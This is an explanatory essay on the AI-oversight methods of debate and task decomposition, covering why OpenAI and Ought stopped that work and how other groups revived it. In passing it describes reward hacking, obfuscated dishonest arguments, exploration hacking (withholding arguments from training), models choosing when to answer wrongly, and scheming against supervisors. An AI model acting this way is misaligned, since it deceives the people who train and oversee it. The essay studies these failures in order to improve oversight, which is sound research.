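# Alignment research programmes revived by other groups after their originators dropped them

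## Debate, task decomposition and what would make stopping premature

Debate and task decomposition are two proposals for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. In debate, two AI debaters argue before a weaker judge, and the judge's verdict sets their rewards in training. In task decomposition, people or models split a hard question into smaller ones, answer those separately and combine the answers. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI set out versions of both in 2018, and the nonprofit Ought spent the next few years testing decomposition. Both organisations later stopped assigning people to the work. Others took it up, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic, New York University, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, part of the British government) and, in 2026, a nonprofit called Resolution. Whether OpenAI and Ought stopped too early depends partly on what the next experiment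 would have needed, which in turn depends on how the methods work.

### The supervision problem

Developers train language models partly on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and training shifts the first model towards outputs that score well. This assumes that people can tell a good output from a bad one.

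In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) ordered tasks by how far that assumption holds. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. Other tasks, such as making an oddly jointed simulated robot do a backflip, are ones people can't demonstrate but can recognise when done. In a third, harder group, a person cannot tell whether a finished answer is right, because the flaw is too subtle or the behaviour too hard to understand without help. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) called such tasks "beyond human scale" and gave economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. A supervisor could wait several years to see whether the economy grew, but feedback that slow is of little use for training.

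Even a judge's occasional mistakes matter in training, because training searches for whatever the judge rewards, mistakes included. In *Writeup*, a report on OpenAI's work of late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compared this to hiring a physicist and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which gives the physicist every reason to be lazy and wrong. They also cited an OpenAI experiment in which human evaluators watched flat video clips of a three-dimensional simulation, and the AI system learned behaviour that looked right only in the clips. Raising the measured reward by exploiting the grader's errors, instead of doing the task better, is usually called reward hacking.

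The problem has since become more practical. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) expect that developers may use each generation of models to judge the training of the next, so the supervisor would by design be weaker than the model it supervises. Scalable oversight refers to methods that try to keep supervision accurate when the supervisor is weaker.

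### Debate as a training method

The game that Irving and colleagues proposed has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "choose the debater who said the most useful true thing".
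5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training moves each towards whatever makes it more likely to win.

The same network can argue both sides of a debate, much as some programs learned Go by playing against themselves. Because people have limited time to judge, a second model can learn to predict their verdicts and judge most of the debates.

Debate was proposed as a way to train a system, rather than as a way for users to answer questions by reading a debate and deciding whom to believe. The debates shape which answers the system learns to give, so once training is over it can stop after step 2 and simply give its answer. Beth Barnes, who ran OpenAI's debate experiments with people, explained the need for training in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. Winning a single debate is evidence for an answer only if the opponent would have raised the relevant criticisms, and it takes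 training to produce such an opponent. Much of the later evidence comes from models not trained to debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran tests of that kind in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and described them as a proxy for debate's value as a training signal.

Irving and colleagues illustrated the game by asking where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge can't compare every destination but can look up how long a passport takes. Bali's beaches and Alaska's summer temperatures never come up, because each debater uses its turns on the point most likely to decide the debate. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she should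 have lost, because Bali had already beaten her first proposal.

Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues were encouraged by a theorem about idealised debaters, but they treated the claim as empirical and listed ways it could fail. Judges might believe whatever they wanted to believe. Training might also go in circles, with both debaters becoming honest and forgetting how to expose lies for lack of practice, until one starts lying again and wins.

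To test whether the opponent contributes anything, researchers need to compare debate with a setup that has no opponent. They usually use consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues devised at New York University for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers while the judge asks questions. A coin toss decides whether the consultant must defend the right answer or the wrong one. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of human feedback, in which the judge depends on one adviser who knows more and may be misleading the judge.

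Consultancy is easy to beat because a coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right only half the time. Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024 that it is probably a weak baseline. They added open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, and a matching open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have chosen itself. They also had the judge answer without help, which is the more demanding comparison because an oversight method achieves little if the judge does no better with it than alone.

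### Iterated amplification and task decomposition

In the AXRP interview, Barnes also split the holiday question into smaller ones: which climates do I like, what do flights to different places cost, and is my passport ready? Three helpers could each answer one without knowing why it was asked. The person who posed the original question would then only need to combine three short answers.

Iterated amplification turns task decomposition into a training procedure. In the version that Christiano and colleagues described, a person H works with a model X. Given a question Q, H writes a subquestion and X answers it. They repeat this a fixed number of times, and then H writes an answer A. Supervised learning trains X to produce A directly from Q. The combined system of H and several copies of X, written Amplify^H(X), should always do somewhat better than X alone, so X always learns from answers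 slightly better than its own.

At first X answers at random, so H answers the easiest questions unaided, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X for easy subquestions and answer slightly harder questions, which X learns in turn. If H asks three subquestions each time and the process repeats for ten levels, the final model approximates a tree with 3^10, or 59,049, questions at the bottom, though nobody ever runs that tree. A second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, which saves most of the human labour.

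The approach depends on whether people can split important questions into smaller ones. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their 2018 experiments could not test this, because the experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written program in place of the human.

Ought made that question its main project, under the name factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment that starts with what a person can work out in 15 minutes at a computer. The person can then also hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of whom has 15 minutes too. Next, every copy gets 100 copies of its own, which makes 10,000 more. Ought wanted to know which problems such an organisation could solve and which it could not, given that no member sees the whole problem. Decomposition in this sense needs no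 training, and either a team of people or a program that calls a language model many times can carry it out.

Debate and amplification start from the same tree of questions and subquestions. Amplification has to learn the answers at every level, while a recursive debate, in which each round takes up one disputed part of the previous round, follows a single path from top to bottom. Irving and colleagues showed the saving with a dispute about prime numbers. In a small version, Alice says there are 173 primes below 1,024. There are 172, but she has counted 1,007, which is 19 times 53. To save the judge from testing a thousand numbers, Alice must give a separate count for each half of the range. Her two counts have to add up to 173, so at least one is false, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After ten divisions only 1,007 remains, and the judge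 checks whether it is prime. For a range of 2^n numbers, the debate needs about n rounds, where a full decomposition needs 2^n checks.

The single path is good evidence about the whole tree only if Bob can tell which half is false. In the prime example, he has to know the true counts. In OpenAI's later experiments with people, some arguments had flaws that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, thought this difficulty might limit amplification as well as debate. Both methods rely on the same tree, so a problem with one often affects the other.

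Debate and amplification differ in who has to find the useful subquestions. In the 2018 form of amplification, the system learns to find them from human examples, so it fails if good subquestions are too hard for people to think of. In debate, the opponent is rewarded for finding them. Irving and colleagues noted that amplification's questioner could also be trained adversarially, which would reduce debate's advantage. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) still described debate in these terms, with the debaters focusing on one branch and human judges ruling only on the last sub-problem.

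### Dropped, revived and carried over

A research programme is a series of projects in which named people pursue one proposed method. An organisation has dropped a programme when it no longer assigns anyone to it, whether or not it has said so. Announcements are a poor guide to whether this has happened. LessWrong's reference page *Ought*, last edited in December 2024, describes Ought as a nonprofit focused on factored cognition, but the latest items on Ought's own list of resources for that project date from September 2022. The clearest sign that OpenAI dropped debate is a passing remark by Barnes, who told AXRP that she was no longer working on it and that her co-author, Paul Christiano, was starting his own organisation.

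A revival is new work on the same core method by a different organisation, such as Michael and colleagues' experiments at New York University. One of those colleagues, Samuel Bowman, also worked at Anthropic. His talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* presented the wider agenda as a fork of the ideas in the 2018 debate paper.

Some programmes were carried to a new organisation by people who had worked on them at the first. The main example is Geoffrey Irving, who was lead author of the 2018 paper at OpenAI and then co-authored *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) at Google DeepMind. He later worked on debate at UK AISI and co-founded Resolution, which began in June 2026 according to Pirate Wires (2026). An originator taking a method to a new employer shows mainly that the originator still believes in it, so it is weaker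 evidence for the method than a fresh judgement by newcomers who choose it after its first sponsor gave it up.

Some cases will be borderline. For example, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen promises theoretical research on minds "in the spirit of" an earlier team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is a looser connection than sharing that team's method.

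### Four tests of "premature"

"Premature" can mean several things, and a decision may be premature in one sense and not in another.

In the narrowest sense, stopping was premature if the reason the organisation gave was unsound given what people knew at the time. Judging this requires reading the documents of the period closely and ignoring everything since, including how the method later performed. Barnes and Christiano reported in December 2020 that they had no fix for arguments whose flaw nobody could find. They added that one possible way around the problem, trusting what a model has learned from data, was probably a subject for theory or machine-learning experiments more than for experiments with people. That is a stronger reason to stop experiments with people than to stop working on debate.

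Another test is whether anyone has since overcome the obstacle. If somebody solved it within a few years with methods available at the start, the first group probably gave up too soon, but if it remains after several well-staffed attempts, stopping looks more justified. Partial solutions make this test hard to apply. Buhl and colleagues believed in 2025 that a new debate protocol, then still unpublished, avoided the problem, provided that small errors in the debaters' probabilities do not change the outcome much. Irving, one of the paper's authors, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." The two statements are compatible if that condition is hard to meet, but the obstacle cannot be called solved.

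An organisation may have good reason to believe in a method and still have no useful next step. In 2018 Irving and colleagues wanted debates in natural language but considered the dialogue models of the day far too weak, so they tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. By 2021 Barnes could suggest fine-tuning GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, to debate. That probably would not have taught anyone much, since Irving said in the 80,000 Hours interview that even the models of 2026 lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial argument. A shorter exchange, with one answer and one criticism, is easier for a model and might have been possible earlier. Feasibility also depends on staff, because a programme that relies on two or three people can become impossible when they leave.

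The last consideration is how much harm the delay did. The obvious measure is the time between the first group's last work and the second group's first, which publication dates exaggerate. OpenAI's last debate report came out in December 2020 and the New York University paper in November 2023, but the New York team was running pilot debates in the autumn of 2022. A gap also does little harm if nothing useful could have happened during it, or if the people who stopped went on to something better. It does more if developers had to choose their training methods in the meantime without results they could have had.

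Later success or failure does not by itself settle whether stopping was premature. If a research director in 2020 had given debate a one-in-five chance of a useful result within two years, and another project of equal value a one-in-two chance, moving staff to the other project would have been the right decision, even if debate later worked. Kenton and colleagues obtained their positive result in 2026 by training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a smaller judge from the same family. Their result is evidence that debate can work with such models, but neither model existed when OpenAI stopped, so OpenAI could not have run that experiment in 2020.

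A study of revived programmes also has a selection problem. People revive programmes they think look promising, so the study will tend to find decisions to stop that look like mistakes. It leaves out methods that an organisation dropped and nobody missed.

### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

| Date | People | Organisation | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Irving and colleagues | OpenAI | Debate |
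| May 2018 | Ought | Ought | Task decomposition |
| October 2018 | Christiano and colleagues | OpenAI | Iterated amplification |
| July–December 2019 | Barnes and colleagues | OpenAI | Debate |
| December 2020 | Barnes and Christiano | OpenAI | Debate |
| September 2022 | Ought | Ought | Task decomposition |
| November 2023 | Michael and colleagues | New York University | Debate |
| November 2023 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Google DeepMind | Debate |
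| July 2024 | Kenton and colleagues | Google DeepMind | Debate |
| May 2025 | Buhl and colleagues | UK AISI | Debate |
| June 2026 | Irving and co-founders | Resolution | Several, including debate |
| August 2026 | Kenton and colleagues | Google DeepMind | Debate |

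## Why OpenAI and Ought stopped: what the documents say

OpenAI seems never to have announced the end of its debate work, and Ought described its change of direction as a continuation. Readers have to piece together their reasons from research reports, a set of slides, interviews and public question-and-answer sessions. At OpenAI, the debate researchers ran into a problem they couldn't solve, and within about two years most of them had left the company or the project. Ought kept going as an organisation but changed its mind about how to study decomposition.

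### OpenAI's debate team, 2019 to 2021

In April 2019 debate was still a growing part of OpenAI's safety work. *Safety at OpenAI* (Irving, 2019), a slide presentation, lists four safety research subteams. One of them, Reflection, studied how to learn what people want by asking them questions. Irving led it, according to the biography accompanying *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?* (Greenberg, 2024), a podcast interview.

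Irving spent most of the talk on debate. He argued that it might align systems much stronger than the judge if the judge's reasoning and morals are both above some threshold, but that otherwise it gets nowhere or ends in disaster. This was mostly an educated guess, which Christiano shared. Irving thought people were probably close to the threshold, so he wanted to measure how close in experiments with real people. One test he proposed was to reward debaters more for lying successfully than for succeeding honestly, and see how large the difference could get before honesty stopped being the winning strategy. OpenAI was trying to hire social scientists for this kind of work.

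Irving's slides already described the problem that later stopped the team. Suppose Alice says there are no black swans, because Bob would have found one if there were. Bob's failure to find one is poor evidence unless he is very good at finding swans. Irving listed five ways to train around this problem, noted drawbacks to four of them, and followed the list with a slide that contained only the words "Something else?"

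In the second half of 2019 the project had four main researchers: Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving. They used human experts in place of AI debaters. When a dishonest debater found a way to win, they changed the rules to prevent it and ran more debates. Barnes and colleagues also wrote down what would count as a positive or negative result, so what happened next can be judged without relying on hindsight. A positive result would be a set of rules that held up against the hardest questions and the most devious dishonest strategies. A negative result would ideally be a clearly stated problem that made debate impossible for some class of questions, though they would also have accepted a single question with a dishonest strategy that reliably won.

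Irving left for DeepMind around this time. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) reports that he spent two years at OpenAI. Since he was working on debate there by May 2018 and took part in the experiments of late 2019, he probably left between the second half of 2019 and the middle of 2020. In their December 2020 report, Barnes and Christiano thanked him for feedback but no longer counted him among the researchers.

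That report had two main researchers, with several helpers and paid debaters. They had fixed a series of weaknesses in the rules before they encountered obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose flaw neither debater can locate. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the team had quickly found and fixed the earlier weaknesses but then got stuck on obfuscated arguments.

By the standard of 2019, this was close to a negative result. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying, and they couldn't see how a judge would tell it from an honest one. They thought debate might still let people check arguments too large to check unaided, provided those arguments were small relative to the computation used in training. But they believed many important decisions would not meet that condition.

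The researchers suggested two approaches. One was to trust what a model has learned from data, which they thought was a matter for theory or machine-learning experiments. The other was to look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws. OpenAI was well placed to pursue either, since it could run machine-learning experiments and employed at least one strong theorist.

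That theorist was Christiano, who left OpenAI in early 2021. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session that opened on 30 April 2021, he said that he mainly wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work on alignment, and that OpenAI wasn't the best place for it. He had generally expected to return to such work at some point. He added that he would probably have gone earlier if Irving's departure had not left him managing the alignment team.

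Christiano probably wanted to leave before he and Barnes published their report, and his answer about leaving mentions neither debate nor obfuscated arguments. The technical problems may still have influenced what he did next. When asked which work he was proudest of, he named making reinforcement learning from human feedback more practical, and a line of theory that had given him a clear picture of the limits of iterated amplification and led to his new project. He still thought that existing ideas about debate and amplification would be of moderate help if powerful AI arrived suddenly.

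Other people left OpenAI at about the same time, including Dario Amodei, the third author of the 2018 debate paper. Christiano was reluctant to speak for them but said the timing was not a complete coincidence. Many of the people he used to talk to had gone, which made staying less valuable. He also thought the reorganisation that followed was a good time to hand over his team, though he wondered whether he was rationalising. Irving told Greenberg that by January 2024 none of the debate paper's authors still worked at OpenAI.

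### What OpenAI kept from debate

The alignment team continued under Jan Leike. Christiano valued it for applying the best available methods to the strongest current models and learning what that takes in practice. He thought that even if alignment turned out not to be very hard, AI developers might fail by doing an ordinary job badly under pressure, and that such teams were the best protection against this. He had spent much of his time at OpenAI trying to start that kind of work, and he still recommended the company to applicants who wanted to do it.

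Leike also had his own method, recursive reward modelling, in which models trained on human feedback help people evaluate the next model. He had been lead author of the proposal at DeepMind. In his 2019 slides, Irving grouped this method with debate and amplification as closely related proposals. Leike, the new head of the team, therefore shared debate's aim of using AI to help supervise AI, but had no particular attachment to debate.

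Whether OpenAI dropped debate depends on how broadly the term is defined. In another podcast interview from July 2022, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Filan (2022) began by asking what had happened to debate. Irving answered that he was still building towards it at DeepMind. He said that debate, in the most general sense, means having models critique themselves. He was fairly confident that developers would do this in some form, but less sure about the rest of the scheme.

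In that general sense, OpenAI had published new debate research a month earlier. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues used human-written criticisms to train language models to criticise summaries. Evaluators who were shown the models' criticisms found about 50% more flaws than those who weren't.

Some of the researchers were the same too. William Saunders had built the web interface for the 2020 debates, and Long Ouyang had been one of the four main researchers in 2019. Even the task had a connection to the earlier work. Irving told Filan that his group at OpenAI had started with summarisation because a judge could, in principle, check a summary against a single article. (He later decided this was wrong, because good summaries also explain jargon and convert currencies.)

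The 2022 method kept debate's idea of showing the judge a possible flaw, but dropped the competition between models. The critic was trained by imitation, not rewarded for beating an opponent, and the model that wrote the summary could not reply. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could recognise flaws they did not state. Debate's rewards are meant to bring out such flaws, so omitting the rewards may have left some of them unstated.

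OpenAI took its work on critics further in 2024, when McAleese and colleagues, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to find mistakes in code. Contractors inserted bugs into code and described them, so the researchers knew what a good criticism should mention. People then rated the criticisms, and their ratings supplied the reward for training. On mistakes that a model had made naturally, raters preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. In a debate, the author of the code could have answered a false report, but here a human reviewer had to notice it.

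The same year, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, by Kirchner and colleagues, kept the adversary but left out the dialogue. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. In some rounds it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced a smaller model, the verifier, and in others for wrong solutions that convinced it. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. As training went on, people working under time pressure checked the prover's solutions more accurately. But the verifier learned from problems with known answers, and debate was meant for questions where no such answers are available.

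Leike co-wrote both 2024 papers, which came out soon after he left OpenAI in May of that year. None of the three projects had two models argue against each other over several turns. OpenAI therefore dropped debate as a research programme but kept the broader aim of having models help people find errors. The work on critics also did little about obfuscated arguments, because a critic that can't locate a flaw can't write anything useful about it.

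The gap is shorter for critiques, the simplest part of debate. OpenAI's first paper on them came a year and a half after the December 2020 report, and some of the same people worked on both.

### Ought's changes of direction

At the end of 2019, Ought finished its factored evaluation experiments, in which groups of people divided up the work of judging answers. It then built Elicit, a software tool it first presented as an aid to forecasters, who could use it to write down probability distributions, track how their beliefs changed and work with others. Ought planned to automate more of the forecasters' reasoning over time, using feedback to keep the automated parts close to how each person wanted to think.

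Ought soon shifted its focus away from forecasting tools. It later explained that for many questions forecasters needed better research and reasoning rather than better forecasting software, so it decided to work on improving research and reasoning. By 2022 Elicit was a research assistant that used language models to find and summarise scientific papers.

In a question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought gave its fullest account of why it had stopped the original experiments. It had found that choosing a task, such as reasoning about essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts, was about as hard as choosing a way to decompose it. When an experiment failed, Ought could not easily tell whether decomposition had failed or a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings seemed brittle, and Ought doubted that they would hold for the systems people would eventually use.

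Unlike Barnes and Christiano at OpenAI, who could describe exactly how the dishonest side was winning, Ought did not know what its failures meant. Results that nobody can interpret are weak evidence about the method, and the natural response is to run a better experiment. Ought argued that a product would provide one, because users would bring real questions and researchers would no longer have to guess which tasks matter.

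Ought also argued that Elicit was still research on task decomposition. It distinguished systems that people supervise step by step from systems trained only on their final results, and meant Elicit to be the first kind. To find out whether a study was double-blind, for example, Elicit could break the question down into whether the participants knew which treatment they had received, then whether there was a placebo, then which paragraphs mentioned placebos, and finally whether a particular paragraph stated that there was one. A small model can answer that last question, and a person can check the answer.

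Ought gave two reasons to prefer such systems. In the short term, they can help with policy or long-range forecasting, where developers have no record of outcomes to train on. In the long term, rewarding only final results encourages reward hacking, which could be catastrophic if the model is powerful enough. Ought also believed that whichever approach became established would be hard to replace, so it saw building working examples as urgent.

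Readers raised several doubts. One asked why the small parts would be any safer than a single large model, and whether a collection of them might become very good at something nobody wanted. Ought replied that smaller models are less likely to scheme without anyone noticing, and that narrow tasks are easier to specify and check. It expected to still need some training on final results, but thought that reducing it would help. This answers the worry about individual parts better than the one about the whole, since harmless steps can still add up to a harmful plan.

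Others worried that a general reasoning tool would help careless or malicious users, or speed up AI development. Ought expected the benefits to outweigh these risks. It argued that if Elicit were useful enough to speed up AI development much, Elicit would also be very useful for safety research. But a tool can easily help one field more than another, and AI development has many more potential users than safety research. Ought conceded that it was not yet serving safety researchers very well and said it was trying to improve.

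The most important doubt here is whether a product can test decomposition at all. When asked why it did not work on alignment directly, Ought cited faster feedback, the value of different groups trying different approaches, and its staff's liking for building things. It also admitted that using a larger model could be the best way to fix some of the product's problems. A company with users to satisfy has a strong reason to do that, but it would then learn nothing about decomposition. Ought also saw the opposite danger, that it might use decomposition where it wasn't needed.

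Ought reported that Elicit had about 1,500 monthly users in its review of 2021 and around 10,000 in August 2022. These figures are decent evidence that researchers found the tool helpful, but they don't show whether splitting a question gives more accurate answers than putting the whole question to one model. To learn that, Ought would have needed to compare the two methods on the same questions.

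According to the overview *What is everyone working on in AI alignment?*, the team building Elicit separated from Ought in September 2023. If the programme included only the experiments with people, Ought dropped it at the end of 2019. If Elicit was also part of it, the work continued at Ought until about 2023 and then moved with the team to a new organisation.

### Obstacle, departures, strategy and weak models

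Only OpenAI had a technical obstacle that its researchers could state precisely. That obstacle probably explains why nobody there was keen to run another round of debates between people. It doesn't explain why nobody followed the report's advice to try theory or machine-learning experiments, for which the departures matter more. Irving had known of the basic difficulty in April 2019, and the team carried on for more than a year after that. By the spring of 2021 Irving and Christiano had both left, and soon afterwards Barnes was no longer working on debate. Irving told Filan that he had hired Barnes to OpenAI for the human experiments, so his exit also removed the person who had built up the project.

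Ought's account contains nothing similar. Ought had ten staff in August 2022 and was recruiting for several roles. It stopped because experiments it could not interpret led it to change strategy.

Strategy may have played some part at OpenAI too. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he and Amodei had disagreed in 2018 or 2019 about how well good behaviour generalises. Amodei thought a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as developers scaled it up. Irving expected this to break down somewhere around human level, beyond which the earlier evidence would be a poor guide. If Amodei was right, debate looks much less urgent. But this is only Irving's account, recalled at least seven years later, and he did not suggest that the disagreement affected staffing. Amodei had also co-written the debate paper.

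Weak models limited both programmes, although neither group gave them as its main reason for stopping. OpenAI's researchers used people as debaters to stand in for AI systems far more capable than any that existed. Irving told Filan in July 2022 that he had still not implemented long debates with many rounds, and that most of the major uncertainties remained. That summer, Ought described language models as barely good enough to replace crowd workers, which limited what it could learn from the models. Even an intact debate team at OpenAI would probably have been limited to theory or single criticisms in 2021.

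All of this comes from public statements by people who had reasons to be tactful or optimistic. Christiano was recommending his former employer to job applicants, and Ought was advertising vacancies in the same posts in which it defended Elicit. Their statements also don't reveal what managers decided in private. OpenAI's leaders may have chosen to end the debate research, or they may have failed to replace the people who left. The answer would affect how much blame OpenAI deserves, and is probably in its unpublished internal plans and hiring records from 2020 and 2021.

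## Who took the work up: people, funding and use by AI companies

Work on debate restarted in two places after OpenAI dropped it. Geoffrey Irving took it to DeepMind, then to the British government and then to Resolution. Separately, Samuel Bowman and his colleagues at New York University (NYU) and Anthropic wrote their own version of the plan and began testing it. The NYU and Anthropic work seems to have stopped around 2024. DeepMind has continued without Irving, who now has far more money than debate researchers have had before, though only part of it is for debate. Companies do not yet seem to use debate to train the models they release.

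### Google DeepMind, with and without Irving

Irving was at DeepMind for about four years, and debate was only part of his job. Resolution credits him with leading the teams that built DeepMind's first large language models. He told 80,000 Hours that on one project, Sparrow, his team trained a model to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, but when they also trained it to write poetry, it would write racist poems. He gives this as one reason he distrusts claims that good behaviour will carry over to new situations. His main debate paper from these years, written with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, came out in November 2023 and contained proofs rather than experiments.

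Irving moved to UK AISI in 2024, and DeepMind continued to work on debate. Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and colleagues published their tests of debate with language models in July 2024, and both men also worked on the training experiments of August 2026. The 2026 paper by Kenton and colleagues has eleven authors, not including Irving, and all were at DeepMind when they did the work.

Brown-Cohen has continued the theoretical work. In February 2026 he, Piliouras and Irving published *Debate is efficient with your time*, on how little of a debate a judge needs to read, with researchers at UK AISI, the University of Haifa and Rutgers. In October he and three theorists from the University of Texas at Austin and Berkeley published a new set of debate rules in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The paper builds on proofs Irving had worked on, but he is not an author.

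DeepMind has not dropped debate by the definition used here, because it still had people working on debate more than two years after Irving left. If the company had kept the programme going mainly to please him, it would probably have moved those people to something else. Irving complained in the 80,000 Hours interview that AI companies do hardly any theoretical work on alignment. DeepMind's theory papers are an exception, but a small one, since they come from a couple of theorists and their outside collaborators.

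### New York University and Anthropic

The work at NYU began by 2022, when Alicia Parrish, a member of Bowman's group, led experiments with very short debates between people. In his late-2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman called debate between AI models in front of a human judge "the main agenda that we're pursuing". He meant the main approach to getting reliable answers from a model to questions no person could otherwise answer, not the main agenda for all of Anthropic's safety research.

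Bowman and Tamera Lanham, of Anthropic, wrote the plan. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, by Ansh Radhakrishnan, describes how the plan differs from the 2018 proposal. The plan's rules impose no structure on the exchange, so the debaters and the judge have to learn what kind of argument is useful. The judge trains beforehand on questions with known answers, reads the whole debate instead of following one disputed line of argument to its end, and may refuse to pick a winner.

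The last of these changes was a response to obfuscated arguments. An honest debater who can't find the flaw no longer has to lose, because the judge can leave the question open. This avoids some wrong answers, but it makes some questions very laborious to settle and others perhaps impossible. Bowman accepted this drawback. He said in his talk that his approach fails whenever the simplest full argument for the right answer is too complicated for any human judge, and that the 2018 proposal had been meant for exactly those cases.

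This is the clearest example of people reviving debate rather than carrying it over, because Bowman, Lanham and Radhakrishnan had not run OpenAI's project. They knew why the project had got stuck, since Bowman's slides cite the report on obfuscated arguments, but they still thought debate was worth trying. They weren't completely independent of the earlier work, though, as the slides thank Irving, Barnes and Christiano among many others, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, co-wrote the 2018 paper.

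Anthropic had also tried debate before 2023 without much success. According to Radhakrishnan, the models in those attempts didn't engage with their opponents and weren't coherent enough for several rounds of argument. His team therefore had each debater write a single opening argument without seeing the other side's. He thought the results justified further work, and his next steps included more varied tasks, human judges and a test of whether debate still works when the models scheme against their supervisors.

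Anthropic and NYU then probably dropped debate, though neither seems to have said so. Akbir Khan, Dan Valentine and John Hughes, all of whom Radhakrishnan had thanked, published a well-known study of debate in February 2024. NYU's follow-up, led by Samuel Arnesen, came out that September. There is little sign of either project after that. When Kenton and colleagues reviewed earlier debate research in August 2026, all the work they cited by Parrish, Radhakrishnan, Arnesen and Julian Michael (who led NYU's 2023 experiments) dated from 2022 to 2024.

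A talk from late 2024, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, suggests why NYU stopped. The speaker, one of the NYU researchers, still believed in debate but said that models were not very good at judging or debating, and that making debate competitive would take something like the investment companies had already put into reinforcement learning from human feedback. The speaker thought that organisations with a lot of staff and computing power might be best placed to do this, and seemed to be leaving it to them. Much of the talk was about a different problem, how to help people work out what they want an AI system to do.

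The case that the work was dropped is weaker for Anthropic, which has the resources NYU lacked and may have continued without publishing. If both did stop, NYU's researchers did so because they lacked the resources for the next experiment, even though their results were encouraging. OpenAI's researchers stopped because they had found a flaw in the method that they couldn't fix.

### UK AISI and its plan of work

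Irving was chief scientist of UK AISI from 2024 to 2026. He told 80,000 Hours that he joined mainly to influence policy, and that governments sometimes listen only to other governments. About a year after he joined, the institute set up an alignment team, and debate became a large part of its work. Pfau said in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that the new team would write safety cases and fund research by others.

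A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In May 2025, UK AISI published a plan to take a proposed alignment method and write the safety case a developer would need if the method worked. The team would turn the steps that still lacked support into well-defined problems, then pay specialists, most of whom had never worked on AI safety, to solve them. Complexity theorists were one such group.

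Debate was the team's worked example. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a developer who has trained a model by debate has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game well. A model could prevent this by holding back its best arguments so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking.
2. The game rewards correct answers if both sides play well. This fails if obfuscated arguments can win, or if human judges reliably make the same mistakes.
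3. The model will behave in much the same way after release. The sketch relies on continuing to train it while it is in use.
4. Giving correct answers most of the time is enough. This is reasonable only where a single wrong answer does little harm, because a capable model might be able to choose when to be wrong.

Dividing the problem like this lets people work on its parts in parallel. A theorist can look for better debate rules while assuming that someone else will deal with exploration hacking. UK AISI thought there were already enough such problems to occupy ten times the existing number of alignment theorists.

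Seven years after the original proposal, the experiments the team called for in its plan still included checking that debate works with people or current models, and finding out whether obfuscated arguments arise in debates between AI systems. Buhl and colleagues noted that most earlier experiments had used a single reading-comprehension dataset and simple debates that did not go through many levels of subquestions.

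One reader of the plan commented that they didn't expect debate to work but were glad the team had still arrived at problems worth solving. A team member agreed that it was important for some of the ideas to be useful without debate. UK AISI's support for the plan is therefore not quite the same as support for debate.

### The Alignment Project

The funding half of the plan became the Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025 with a little over £15 million, a large sum for the field at the time. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, the largest philanthropic funder, Open Philanthropy, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

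The project's funding had reached £27 million by the time it announced its first grants. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which 60 succeeded. The project's partners include governments, foundations and AI companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

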